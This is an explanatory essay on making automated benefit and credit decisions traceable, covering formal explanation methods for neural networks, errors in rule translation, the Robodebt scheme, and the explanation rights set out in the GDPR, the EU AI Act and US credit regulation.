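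The office translates the rules only once, so the wrong sign in R3 affects every non-citizen with exactly 12 months of registration until somebody corrects it. It translates the facts separately for each claim, so if the model misreads one claimant's letter and records 8 months instead of 18, the mistake affects only that claimant. A lawyer can review four rules carefully, but the office would have to rely on claimants to check the facts from ten thousand letters.

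### Catching translation errors

The solver returns an error only for text that it cannot process. "Months registered > 12" is well formed, so it produces no error.

The office could have the model translate the regulation five times and keep the majority version. If each translation had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, three or more of the five would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the model mistranslates a phrase once, it may make the same mistake every time, and all five translations would then agree on a wrong version.

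Comparing the text of two translations is also not enough, because "months ≥ 12" and "not (months < 12)" look different but are equivalent. A solver can compare two translations by searching for a case in which one holds and the other fails. For "months ≥ 12" and "months > 12", it finds months = 12. For "months ≥ 12" and "months > 11", the result depends on how the office counts months. If the office records only whole months, the two rules are equivalent, but if it records fractions, they give different results for someone with 11.5 months.

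An equivalence check therefore gives a person a concrete question to answer, which is whether someone who has held registration for exactly 12 months should qualify. A caseworker can answer this without reading any logic. This is a better form of review than having the language model translate the formal rule back into English, because the model might use the familiar phrase "at least 12 months" and hide the mistake.

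These remedies don't help if every version contains the same error, because the solver has no disagreement to find. They also don't detect a rule missing from every version, such as an exception for students that appears in a separate document. Some terms also have no obvious translation. If Ana has a lodger, the regulation may not settle whether her household has three members or four, yet the formal file needs a number, and the solver will treat whichever one the model outputs as a fact.

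### Which inputs guarantee a decision

The office may let a network decide, for example because nobody can write rules for the task. A prover can then establish facts about the network's decisions. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, describes methods that start from one input and look for a condition under which the network is certain to give the same output.

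The simplest condition is a list of input values. An *abductive explanation* is a set of inputs whose present values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. It is minimal if removing any input from the set destroys the guarantee. A *contrastive explanation* is a set of inputs whose values can be changed to alter the output while all the other inputs stay the same. It is minimal if no smaller subset of it is enough.

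The rule "(x1 and x2) or x3" outputs 1 for the input (1, 1, 0), where 1 means true. Keeping x1 and x2 at 1 guarantees this output whatever x3 is. Keeping only one of them at 1 does not, because the other could change to 0 while x3 is 0. The only minimal abductive explanation is therefore {x1, x2}. The minimal contrastive explanations are {x1} and {x2}, since changing either one to 0 makes the output 0. Changing x3 to 1 leaves the output at 1, so x3 appears in neither kind of explanation.

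A *hitting set* of several sets contains at least one member of each. Each kind of explanation determines the other, because the explanations of one kind are always the minimal hitting sets of the explanations of the other kind. For example, the minimal hitting set of {x1} and {x2} is {x1, x2}, and the minimal hitting sets of {x1, x2} are {x1} and {x2}. If an abductive explanation shared no input with some contrastive explanation, all the inputs in the contrastive one would be free to change, and changing them could alter the output that the abductive one should guarantee. Conversely, if a set of inputs includes a member of every contrastive explanation, the inputs outside it cannot alter the output, so the set guarantees the output.

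A minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. With the input (1, 1, 1), the same rule has two minimal abductive explanations, {x3} and {x1, x2}. A program that returns {x1, x2} is correct because neither value can be removed from the set, even though the value of x3 alone would have been enough.

### Testing one input at a time

The survey uses a small network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4. In simplified form, it computes:

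- h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)

The network outputs class 1 if h1 is at least four times h2, and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), h1 is 5 and h2 is 0, so it outputs class 1.

To explain why a network's output is class 1 rather than class 2, a program writes the network as a formula and adds the condition that the output is class 2. It fixes some of the inputs and uses a solver to check whether any values of the others satisfy the formula. If none do, the fixed inputs guarantee class 1. Because the formula contains arithmetic as well as "and" and "or", the program needs an *SMT solver*, which extends satisfiability search to numbers. The solver has two cases to consider for each ReLU unit, active (above 0) or inactive. Fifty units can produce up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, although a solver can often rule out many of them at once.

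The program starts with all three inputs fixed and frees them one at a time:

1. Free x1, keeping x2 = 1 and x3 = 3. No value of x1 gives class 2, so leave it free.
2. Free x2 as well, keeping x3 = 3. The input (0, 4, 3) gives class 2, because h1 is 3 and h2 is 1. Fix x2 again.
3. Free x3 as well as x1, keeping x2 = 1. The input (0, 1, 0) gives class 2, because h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. Fix x3 again.

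The result is {x2, x3}. If the program had freed x2 first, it would have found {x1, x3}, the explanation in the survey. Both are minimal, and so is {x1, x2}. An office that reports only one of them makes the remaining input look irrelevant, although only the order of the tests determines which input is left out.

This method needs one query per input, or 784 queries for a small picture of a handwritten digit. Binary search can test inputs in groups, which takes fewer queries if the explanation is short. The program can also look for inputs that can each change the class alone. Every abductive explanation includes these inputs, so the program can hold them fixed immediately.

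Each query can still be slow, so many explanations cover only small changes. They guarantee that the class stays the same if the chosen inputs keep their values and no other input moves by more than a set distance. For a picture, this means that slight changes elsewhere cannot alter the label, but the guarantee does not cover a completely different background.

### Faster proofs from approximate bounds

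*Abstract interpretation* calculates bounds instead of splitting into cases. In the survey's network, fix x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 and let x2 range from 0 to 4. Then h1 is 5, and the input to h2 lies between −4 and 0, so h2 is always 0. This single calculation proves that the network predicts class 1 for every value of x2 in this range.

The drawback is that the bounds can be too loose. If one unit holds x and another holds 1 − x, their sum is always 1. A program that tracks only the range of each unit, 0 to 1, computes a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. Loose bounds never cause the program to certify a false guarantee, but they may prevent it from certifying a true one. It then has to keep an input fixed that could have been free.

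*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds to free many inputs together. Inputs that are safe to free separately may not be safe to free together. With the rule "(x1 and x2) or x3" and the input (1, 1, 1), changing either x1 or x3 to 0 leaves the output at 1, but changing both makes it 0. FAME therefore adds up the worst-case effect of each freed input.

In one of their examples, the correct class leads one rival by 10 points and another by 20. Freeing an input can cost at most this much of each lead:

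| Input | Lead of 10 | Lead of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

FAME calculates the largest share of any lead that each input could remove. This is 40 per cent for A, 70 per cent for B and 30 per cent for C, so it frees C first and then A. Together they could reduce the first lead by 5 and the second by 11, which is safe. Freeing B as well could reduce the first lead by 12, more than its full value of 10, so B stays fixed. FAME then calculates new bounds and tries again, limiting how many further inputs may vary at once so that the bounds are tighter.

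Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, which uses binary search and an exact verifier. They ran both on a laptop-class processor with networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. The fully connected networks had only two hidden layers of ten units each, and the convolutional ones, which apply the same weights to every small patch of a picture, were also small. The table gives the average number of inputs that stayed fixed and the average time per explanation:

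| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on every network. Boumazouza and colleagues also say its explanations are consistently smaller, but on the fully connected sign network they were larger. Even 225 fixed pixels out of 784 is a lot for a person to look at, especially since the other pixels could change only slightly.

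They also tried a deeper network, ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional and two fully connected layers and recognises objects in pictures of 1,024 pixels. The exact method ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about 5 pixels on average, because the bounds were loose. Repeated rounds freed about 476 and took 32 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics processor. The figure for the complete procedure is lower, at 241 pixels, which is hard to reconcile with the 476 from repeated rounds because the complete procedure adds a step that should only free more pixels.

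*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a related method, FaVeX, which reuses work from earlier queries and looks for counterexamples in a restricted space. The paper also changes the definition of an explanation to allow for inputs that the verifier could neither clear nor show to matter. An exact verifier leaves no such inputs, so the definition then becomes the usual one. FaVeX's developers claim meaningful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units. These networks are far larger than the digit networks, but the largest language models have trillions of weights, so none of these tools could explain the translator in Ana's solver pipeline.

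### Explanations that relate inputs to each other

A list of fixed values covers very few cases. In the survey's network, fixing x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 guarantees class 1 only along a line. Intervals cover more: x1 between 1 and 4 and x3 between 3 and 4 also guarantee class 1, and they include three-sixteenths of all possible inputs. The condition x1 + x3 ≥ 4 covers half of them. Since x2 is at most 4, it cannot exceed x1 + x3, so h2 stays at 0. No list of separate intervals can express this condition, because the lowest allowed x1 depends on x3.

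*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) finds such conditions by *Craig interpolation*. The method starts with two contradictory statements. The first gives the exact input, here (1, 1, 3), and the second combines a description of the network with the claim that it chooses class 2. An interpolant is a third statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only the variables they share, which are the network's inputs. The condition x1 + x3 ≥ 4 is an interpolant in this example. The solver extracts an interpolant from its proof of the contradiction, so it needs only one query, however many inputs there are.

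They tested this on three kinds of network:

| Task | Inputs | Units in hidden layers | Time per explanation | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of heart attack | 13 | 50 | 0.04 s | 51 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20 and 10 | 0.3 s | 46 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 | 10 s | 209 |

These figures are for one of five versions of interpolation. The version that produced the most permissive conditions needed about 67,000 inequalities for a digit. On the heart-attack network, finding a minimal abductive explanation took 13 queries and 0.08 seconds and left only 38 per cent of the inputs free. Interpolation took half as long and allowed every input to vary, though only in combination with the others.

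Fifty-one inequalities are still too many to read. Labbaf and colleagues can remove the redundant ones. Combined with a slightly stricter version of interpolation, this reduced the heart-attack explanations from 51 inequalities to about 4, but raised the time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. On the obesity and digit networks, the full reduction did not finish within the time limit.

The guarantee covers only the network's behavior, which may not match the real world. For example, one explanation links a high risk of heart attack to greater age and lower blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues say this relation resembles real-world phenomena, but doctors usually regard high blood pressure as the danger. If the network treats low blood pressure as a risk, a formal explanation can reveal this, and a cardiologist can judge whether it reflects a real pattern in the patients or a fault in the data.

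### Reaching deeper networks

Interpolation scales well with the number of inputs but badly with the number of layers, because each layer adds cases for the solver. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the cases by using information from the run they want to explain. They record which units were active for that input, and use the record in two ways:

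- *Guiding* makes the solver try the recorded case first. This changes only its control strategy, so it can still consider the other case.
- *Fixing* removes the other case from the formula. To keep the guarantee true, the final explanation must then require the unit to stay in its recorded state.

Fixing is simple enough to do by hand on the two-unit network from Ana's office. Let y be her years of registration and r her income divided by the limit. Both units were active for Ana, with h1 = 1.2 and h2 = 0.5. As long as they stay active, neither ReLU changes anything, and the number that enters the sigmoid is

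1.5(2y − r − 1) − 0.8(3r − y − 0.4) = 3.8y − 3.9r − 1.18.

The network approves a claim if this is above 0. For Ana it is 5.7 − 3.12 − 1.18 = 1.4, as before. Her approval therefore has an explanation with three conditions: h1 is active, h2 is active, and 3.8y is greater than 3.9r + 1.18. The first is redundant, because if h2 is positive and the total is above 0, h1 must be positive as well. Two conditions remain:

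- 3r − y > 0.4
- 3.8y > 3.9r + 1.18

The network is certain to approve anyone who meets both conditions, including people whose cases nobody has tested. One is the claimant with three years of registration and an income 20 per cent above the limit, who has no right to the benefit. The second condition shows why the network approves this claimant. An extra 10 percentage points of income, relative to the limit, takes only about five more weeks of registration to offset. R1 allows no such exchange, so an auditor who read this explanation would know that the network was not applying the rules, even though its decision about Ana was correct.

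On larger networks, the savings determine whether the method works. Kolárik and colleagues trained networks with up to 14 layers for pictures and up to 8 for medical data, with 50 units in each hidden layer, and allowed between 5 and 15 minutes per explanation. The earlier interpolation method never finished on networks with more than four layers. Fixing every unit was fastest on the medical and traffic-sign networks, but it sometimes exceeded the time limit on deep networks for digits and objects because the solver ran into numerical problems with so many constraints. A mixture of fixing and guiding usually came first or second. This mixture compared the input with a slightly altered one that the network classified differently, and fixed every unit except those that switched between the two.

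Fixing made explanations broader on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, although one would expect the added conditions to make them narrower. With one version of interpolation, every explanation from fixing all the units covered at least as much as the one from guiding. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the region in which the units keep their states is still large, and that the simpler formula is easier to generalise.

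The resulting formulas can take up megabytes, compared with kilobytes for VeriX. To present a formula for a digit, the developers calculate a picture showing how far pixels can darken without changing the label. This takes a few seconds, but the picture shows only one point of the region that the formula describes. According to the survey, readability and generality often conflict. Here, the person sees a picture that is easier to read but less general than the formula the proof concerns.

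Kolárik and colleagues also treat the network's numbers as exact, whereas real hardware rounds them. They say formulas that include rounding are much harder to handle. If a claimant's score is very close to the threshold, rounding could reverse the decision, and the proof would not cover this.

### A guarantee without steps

An abductive explanation lists the decisive inputs but contains no line of reasoning, so two systems that follow different policies can have the same explanation for a decision. For example, a program could apply R1, R3 and R4 to claimants who are not citizens. Its only minimal abductive explanation for Ana is her registration together with her income relative to the limit, since changing either one enough would lead to a refusal. The two-unit network follows a different policy but has the same explanation for Ana.

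Richer explanations, such as the sloping condition 3.8y > 3.9r + 1.18, can distinguish these two systems, but not two systems that give the same output for every input, because explanations are defined only in terms of inputs and outputs. For example, a program that adds by carrying and one that adds by turning a dial have the same explanations for every sum, so distinguishing them requires examining their internal workings.

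The guarantee also covers every combination of inputs that the formula permits, including some that never occur. Suppose no real claimant has both ten years of registration and an income of zero. Unless the formula excludes that combination, the prover will still treat it as a possible counterexample, and may then list an input as necessary when it makes no difference for any real person. Adding conditions that exclude unrealistic inputs would shorten the explanation, but somebody would have to state those conditions correctly, much as somebody had to translate the regulation.

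For many complaints, though, the inputs matter more than the steps. Suppose a network also receives each claimant's nationality. If some abductive explanation for a refusal doesn't include nationality, the network would still have refused the claim if only the claimant's nationality had been different. A chain of thought that never mentions nationality cannot establish this. The proof doesn't rule out indirect discrimination, because another input, such as the district where the claimant lives, may correlate closely with nationality.

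Contrastive explanations can also show exactly what would have to change. The two-unit network refuses the claimant with exactly 12 months of registration and an income of 1,200. The registration and the income are each a contrastive explanation, because changing either one alone can reverse the refusal. The network would approve the claim after about 13.6 months of registration with the same income, or with an income below about 1,008 and the same registration. A letter that gave these figures would contain no reasoning, but it would describe the network accurately, and the claimant could compare it with a regulation that requires 12 months of registration and allows an income of 1,500.

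## What traceability contributes to trust in automated decisions

Claimants who trust a benefits office rely on its decisions without checking them. The office is trustworthy if its decisions are reliably correct and lawful. A fluent letter with invented reasons can make claimants trust a bad network, while people whom an office once treated unfairly may distrust it long after it has installed a sound rule program. More trust is therefore not an improvement in itself. Traceability is valuable if it helps people rely on correct decisions and challenge wrong ones.

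### The argument from checkable reasons

The argument that traceability does this has three premises:

- Anyone who makes a decision that seriously affects a person owes that person reasons they can check.
- A derivation names the facts and rules on which a decision rests.
- Someone who knows those facts and rules can locate an error and contest it.

If all three are true, Ana can rely on a decision because she or an adviser has checked it, not only because the office is usually right. If she can also verify the facts and rules in a derivation, she can check it to find out whether her own decision is wrong, which she can't learn from a network's error rate.

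The duty to give reasons varies in strength from one decision to another. If an office gives away spare theatre tickets by lot, it owes the losers a fair draw, but there is no further reason why a particular person lost. A patient may care more about a correct diagnosis than about how the doctor reached it. Ana's case is different because the regulation entitles her to the benefit if she meets its conditions. If the office refuses her, it is claiming that she fails one of those conditions, so it should be able to say which one.

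### What a refused claimant can dispute

Suppose the office refuses Ana and sends her this derivation:

1. Ana's income is 1,600.
2. The limit for a household of three is 1,500, so R4 does not put her on low income.
3. No other rule can put her on low income, so she is not on low income.
4. Nobody is eligible without being on low income. Ana is not eligible.

She can dispute a fact. If her payslip gives 1,200, line 1 is false, and the office only has to correct her file.

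She can also dispute a rule. If the government has raised the limit to 1,700 and the office never updated R4, the derivation is valid but relies on an outdated rule. The office can then search its derivations for other households of three that it refused because of the old limit and reopen those with incomes up to 1,700, so one successful complaint can also correct decisions for people who never complained.

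Or she can dispute how the office applied the rule. Perhaps 400 of the 1,600 she received was her employer's repayment of travel costs. She accepts the figure and R4 but denies that the repayment is "income". If she wins, other claimants with travel repayments may deserve the same treatment. The office can't find them from its derivations, because each file contains only a total.

A claimant can't raise any of these disputes from a score alone. Suppose the two-unit network's refusal letter to the claimant with exactly 12 months of registration gives only the score of 0.38 and the pass mark of 0.5. The claimant has nothing to check. If the letter also lists the two inputs, the claimant can check them, but both are correct. The error is in how the network treats 12 months of registration, and the letter contains no rule to compare with the regulation. The claimant could still appeal by showing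 that someone with these facts qualifies under R1, R3 and R4, but would have to write the derivation that the office didn't supply.

### Terms that rules leave open

Ana's travel costs raise a problem that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described in 1958. A rule that forbids taking vehicles into a park clearly applies to cars, but it may or may not apply to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general term has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area, the penumbra, where its application is debatable. In the penumbra, somebody has to decide whether the rule applies, because the answer doesn't follow from logic alone. Hart later called this the *open texture* of rules.

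Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. He imagined a group that wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but a rule meant to keep the park quiet and safe may not apply to it.

A program that applies the park rule needs a fact such as "a bicycle is a vehicle". Its derivation then has two steps: bicycles are vehicles, and vehicles are forbidden, so bicycles are forbidden. The logic is valid, but the only debatable point, whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, has become a premise that looks like any other entry in the file. "Ana's income is 1,600" similarly depends on a decision about travel costs that the entry doesn't show.

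Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues ran into this difficulty in 1986, when they translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Horn rules. Large parts of the Act fit this form well. For example, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled there. A program can work backward from "this person is a citizen" to the date and place of birth and the status of each parent, then display the derivation.

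But the Act also requires applicants for naturalisation to be of good character, which it does not define. A program can put the question to an official and treat the answer as a fact, or its designers can add rules, such as one that anyone convicted in the last three years is not of good character. Such rules make decisions more predictable, but they also settle in advance cases that Parliament left to an official's judgment. Unless the office allowed exceptions, an applicant convicted of a trivial offence could not argue that they were still of good character.

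A derivation names the facts and rules behind a decision, but a "fact" may itself be a judgment that needs reasons. The derivation still narrows the dispute, since an applicant refused for bad character learns that residence and language were not the problem. To contest the character finding, the applicant needs the official's reasons, so the office should store them with the finding. A network trained on earlier character decisions could supply the finding instead, perhaps more consistently than a group of officials, but the disputed part of the derivation would then rest on a score.

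### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, simple, traceable reasoning harmed people on a large scale. The Department of Human Services proposed the scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, and it began in 2015. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later government inquiry, the scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*.

Averaging takes a person's annual income from tax records and spreads it evenly over the year. With invented figures, suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stopped working and claimed a benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight. The calculation goes as follows:

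1. The tax office recorded A$26,000 for the year.
2. The year has 26 fortnights, so the student earned A$1,000 in each.
3. An income of A$1,000 reduces the benefit by A$400 a fortnight.
4. The student claimed for 13 fortnights without this reduction and owes A$5,200.

The student owes nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but line 2 follows only if the student earned the same amount in every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. The assumption fits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

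Mortgage Business reports that Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

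Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, published her report in July 2023. She found that the scheme's use of averaging did not give accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. SBS quotes her calling the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal". In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The New Daily reports that the inquiry heard evidence of officials ignoring serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

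People found the error in this method early. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* states that numerous decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Contesting the error could free one person from a debt, but it didn't make the department stop using the method on everyone else. Because the error was traceable, the department could have corrected many decisions at once, but it didn't do so.

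This counts against the third premise if "contest" means getting the fault corrected. A claimant also needs to know how the office calculated the debt, have time to appeal, and reach a body that can change the method as well as decide the individual case. Many people who receive an official demand will pay without appealing.

Robodebt's simplicity probably helped critics identify a single fault that a court could rule on. If the department had used a neural network to estimate each debt, a tribunal could still have cancelled individual debts for lack of evidence, without knowing how the network worked. But it would have been harder to show that thousands of wrong debts had the same cause, and the department could have called each one an isolated error. One case cannot show how much sooner the scheme ended because its method was simple, and it still ran for more than four years.

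Averaging also shows the difference between recording a calculation and stating its premises. A log of the division by 26 looks complete even though it omits the assumption that earnings were the same in every fortnight. A derivation of "the student earned A$1,000 in this fortnight" would need that assumption as a premise, and an official who had to enter it would have been making a false claim about many of the people concerned.

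### Interpretable models, tested accuracy and verified procedure

Researchers disagree about whether to demand traceable reasons. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged organisations to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She argued that if a separate explanation always agreed with the opaque model, people could use the explanation instead. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong in those cases, and readers can't tell which cases they are.

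Rudin also argues, contrary to a common assumption, that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, at least when the data is a table of meaningful variables. One of her examples is a model that uses three rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that is used in American courts and has a secret formula.

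But a rule can be easy to read without giving an acceptable reason. The first of those three rules predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20. A young man with no record can confirm that his age and sex are correct and still object that neither is something he did. Rudin can answer that the man knows what to object to, whereas someone given a secret score does not. That is an advantage, but the grounds for the objection have to come from law or ethics.

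In the same year, the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because experience showed that it was effective. Medicine also has a long history of convincing explanations for treatments that didn't help. London therefore thinks that medicine should require proof that a system is accurate for a specific use, and that insisting on an explanation could lead to deaths. If an opaque system diagnoses 95 per cent of patients correctly and an interpretable one 90 per cent, choosing the interpretable one means 50 more wrong diagnoses for every 1,000 patients.

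London's argument is hard to answer when later events show whether a decision was right, as when a biopsy confirms a tumour. No later event will show whether Ana was eligible. To measure a network's accuracy on benefit claims, the office would need a set of correct decisions, which experts could produce only by applying the regulation to the facts. London could reply that experts need to decide only a sample of claims, and the office could use the network for the rest. But a sample of 1,000 claims may contain hardly anyone with exactly 12 months of registration, so the network could wrongly refuse every such claimant and still have good average accuracy.

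In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six colleagues argued that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Even experts may be unable to tell from the code how a program will behave, publication can reveal private data or help people cheat, and outsiders can't tell whether the published code is the code that was used. They proposed verifying *procedural regularity* instead, meaning that the decision-maker fixed its policy in advance and applied the same policy to everyone.

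Cryptographic commitments, which can prove that an office used the same network weights for every claimant, also work for rules. Ana's office could commit to R1 to R4 before it received any claims, then attach to each decision a proof that it followed from these rules and the declared inputs. If a supervisor's note had changed the outcome, no valid proof would exist. Ana could confirm that the office applied the same rules to other people without seeing their files, which she couldn't do with only the derivation of her own decision.

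The method would not have stopped Robodebt. The department could have committed to income averaging, applied it identically to everyone and proved that it had done so. Kroll and his colleagues can reply that verification is meant to work alongside political and legal oversight. A court or parliament still has to examine the policy, and the proofs then show that the department follows the policy that was examined.

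Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of decision in mind. Tested accuracy is a good standard for a diagnosis, but a lottery can offer little more than proof that it followed its procedure. Where the law defines the correct answer, as it does for Ana, a decision needs reasons that someone can check against the law. Loans are harder to classify because a lender can test its predictions against later repayments, which favours London's view, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

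### What European law requires

Most of the main European and American rules require an explanation, and one requires a log, but none requires a derivation in the logical sense.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person concerned | An explanation of how the decision came about | Now |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Mainly providers, users and regulators of the system | A log of events | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
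| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Instructions and an explanation of its outputs | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person concerned | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Originally from August 2026 |
| US Regulation B, § 1002.9 | The credit applicant | The principal reasons for a refusal | Now |

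Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the people affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in a case about a mobile phone contract. An operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the Court calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this information inadequate. The information also contradicted the assessment, because it suggested that she was creditworthy.

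An expert appointed by a second Austrian court proposed that the company disclose much more, including the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have redone the calculation and tested whether the company treated similar people alike.

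The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complete execution log or a long derivation without a readable summary would therefore fail. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. The Court added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

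Because of the word "actually", the explanation must be faithful as well as clear, so a simple account that doesn't match the real calculation is not enough. If the result that Dun & Bradstreet reported to CK differed from the one the phone operator received, the company has to explain how it produced the operator's result.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent changes in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a contrastive explanation, such as telling the claimant with 12 months of registration that the two-unit network would have approved the claim after about 13.6 months. Because that figure conflicts with the regulation, the claimant would have grounds for appeal.

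Companies can't refuse to explain an automated decision by calling the method a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this private examination as an *in camera* procedure. The authority or court might then check a full calculation while the person receives only a summary.

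Article 22 also limits who can benefit, because it covers only decisions that are solely automated. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. This answers the argument, sometimes made by lenders, that a score is only advice and somebody else makes the decision. But if a caseworker seriously reviews each recommendation, the decision may no longer be solely automated.

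The GDPR guarantees human intervention and the right to contest an automated decision when that decision rests on a contract or on consent. When a statute authorises the decision instead, as may happen at a public office like Ana's, the statute must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR doesn't list them. Ana would still have her right to an explanation under Article 15, though how she could use it would depend partly on national law.

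The AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many used to decide on credit, jobs and public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. This log need not be a full execution log. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, in this case Ana's office, to interpret its output and use it properly, but it does not give Ana that information.

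A log of events can omit the evidence behind a decision. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail, which can show that a manager approved a recommendation at a certain time, from a decision trail, which also shows what evidence was available and what the manager saw. If the system left Ana's payslip out of its summary of her file, a record of the caseworker's approval would not show the omission.

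The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for systems built into regulated products.

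Article 86 is the part of the Act that people like Ana could invoke themselves. *Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can help a claimant whose caseworker relied on a score but made the final decision.

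Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so its date may not have changed. But it covers only high-risk systems. An office could argue that no stand-alone system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027, and a court may have to settle the question.

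Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may therefore limit its practical effect. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) insists that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that only lists "income" and "length of registration" as the main elements might satisfy the wording of Article 86 without meeting BEUC's standard.

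The AI Act may not cover simple programs, because its exclusion for rules defined solely by people could apply to a program that divides an annual income by 26. The GDPR has no such exception, so people harmed by a European version of Robodebt might be entitled to an explanation under the GDPR but not under the AI Act. The GDPR's protection could change, since White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in 2026 that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

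### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower but more specific duty. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau regulation, a lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. If the decision were about a loan, a letter giving only the two-unit network's 0.38 would therefore break the rule.

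The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must not leave out a principal reason, even if applicants would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

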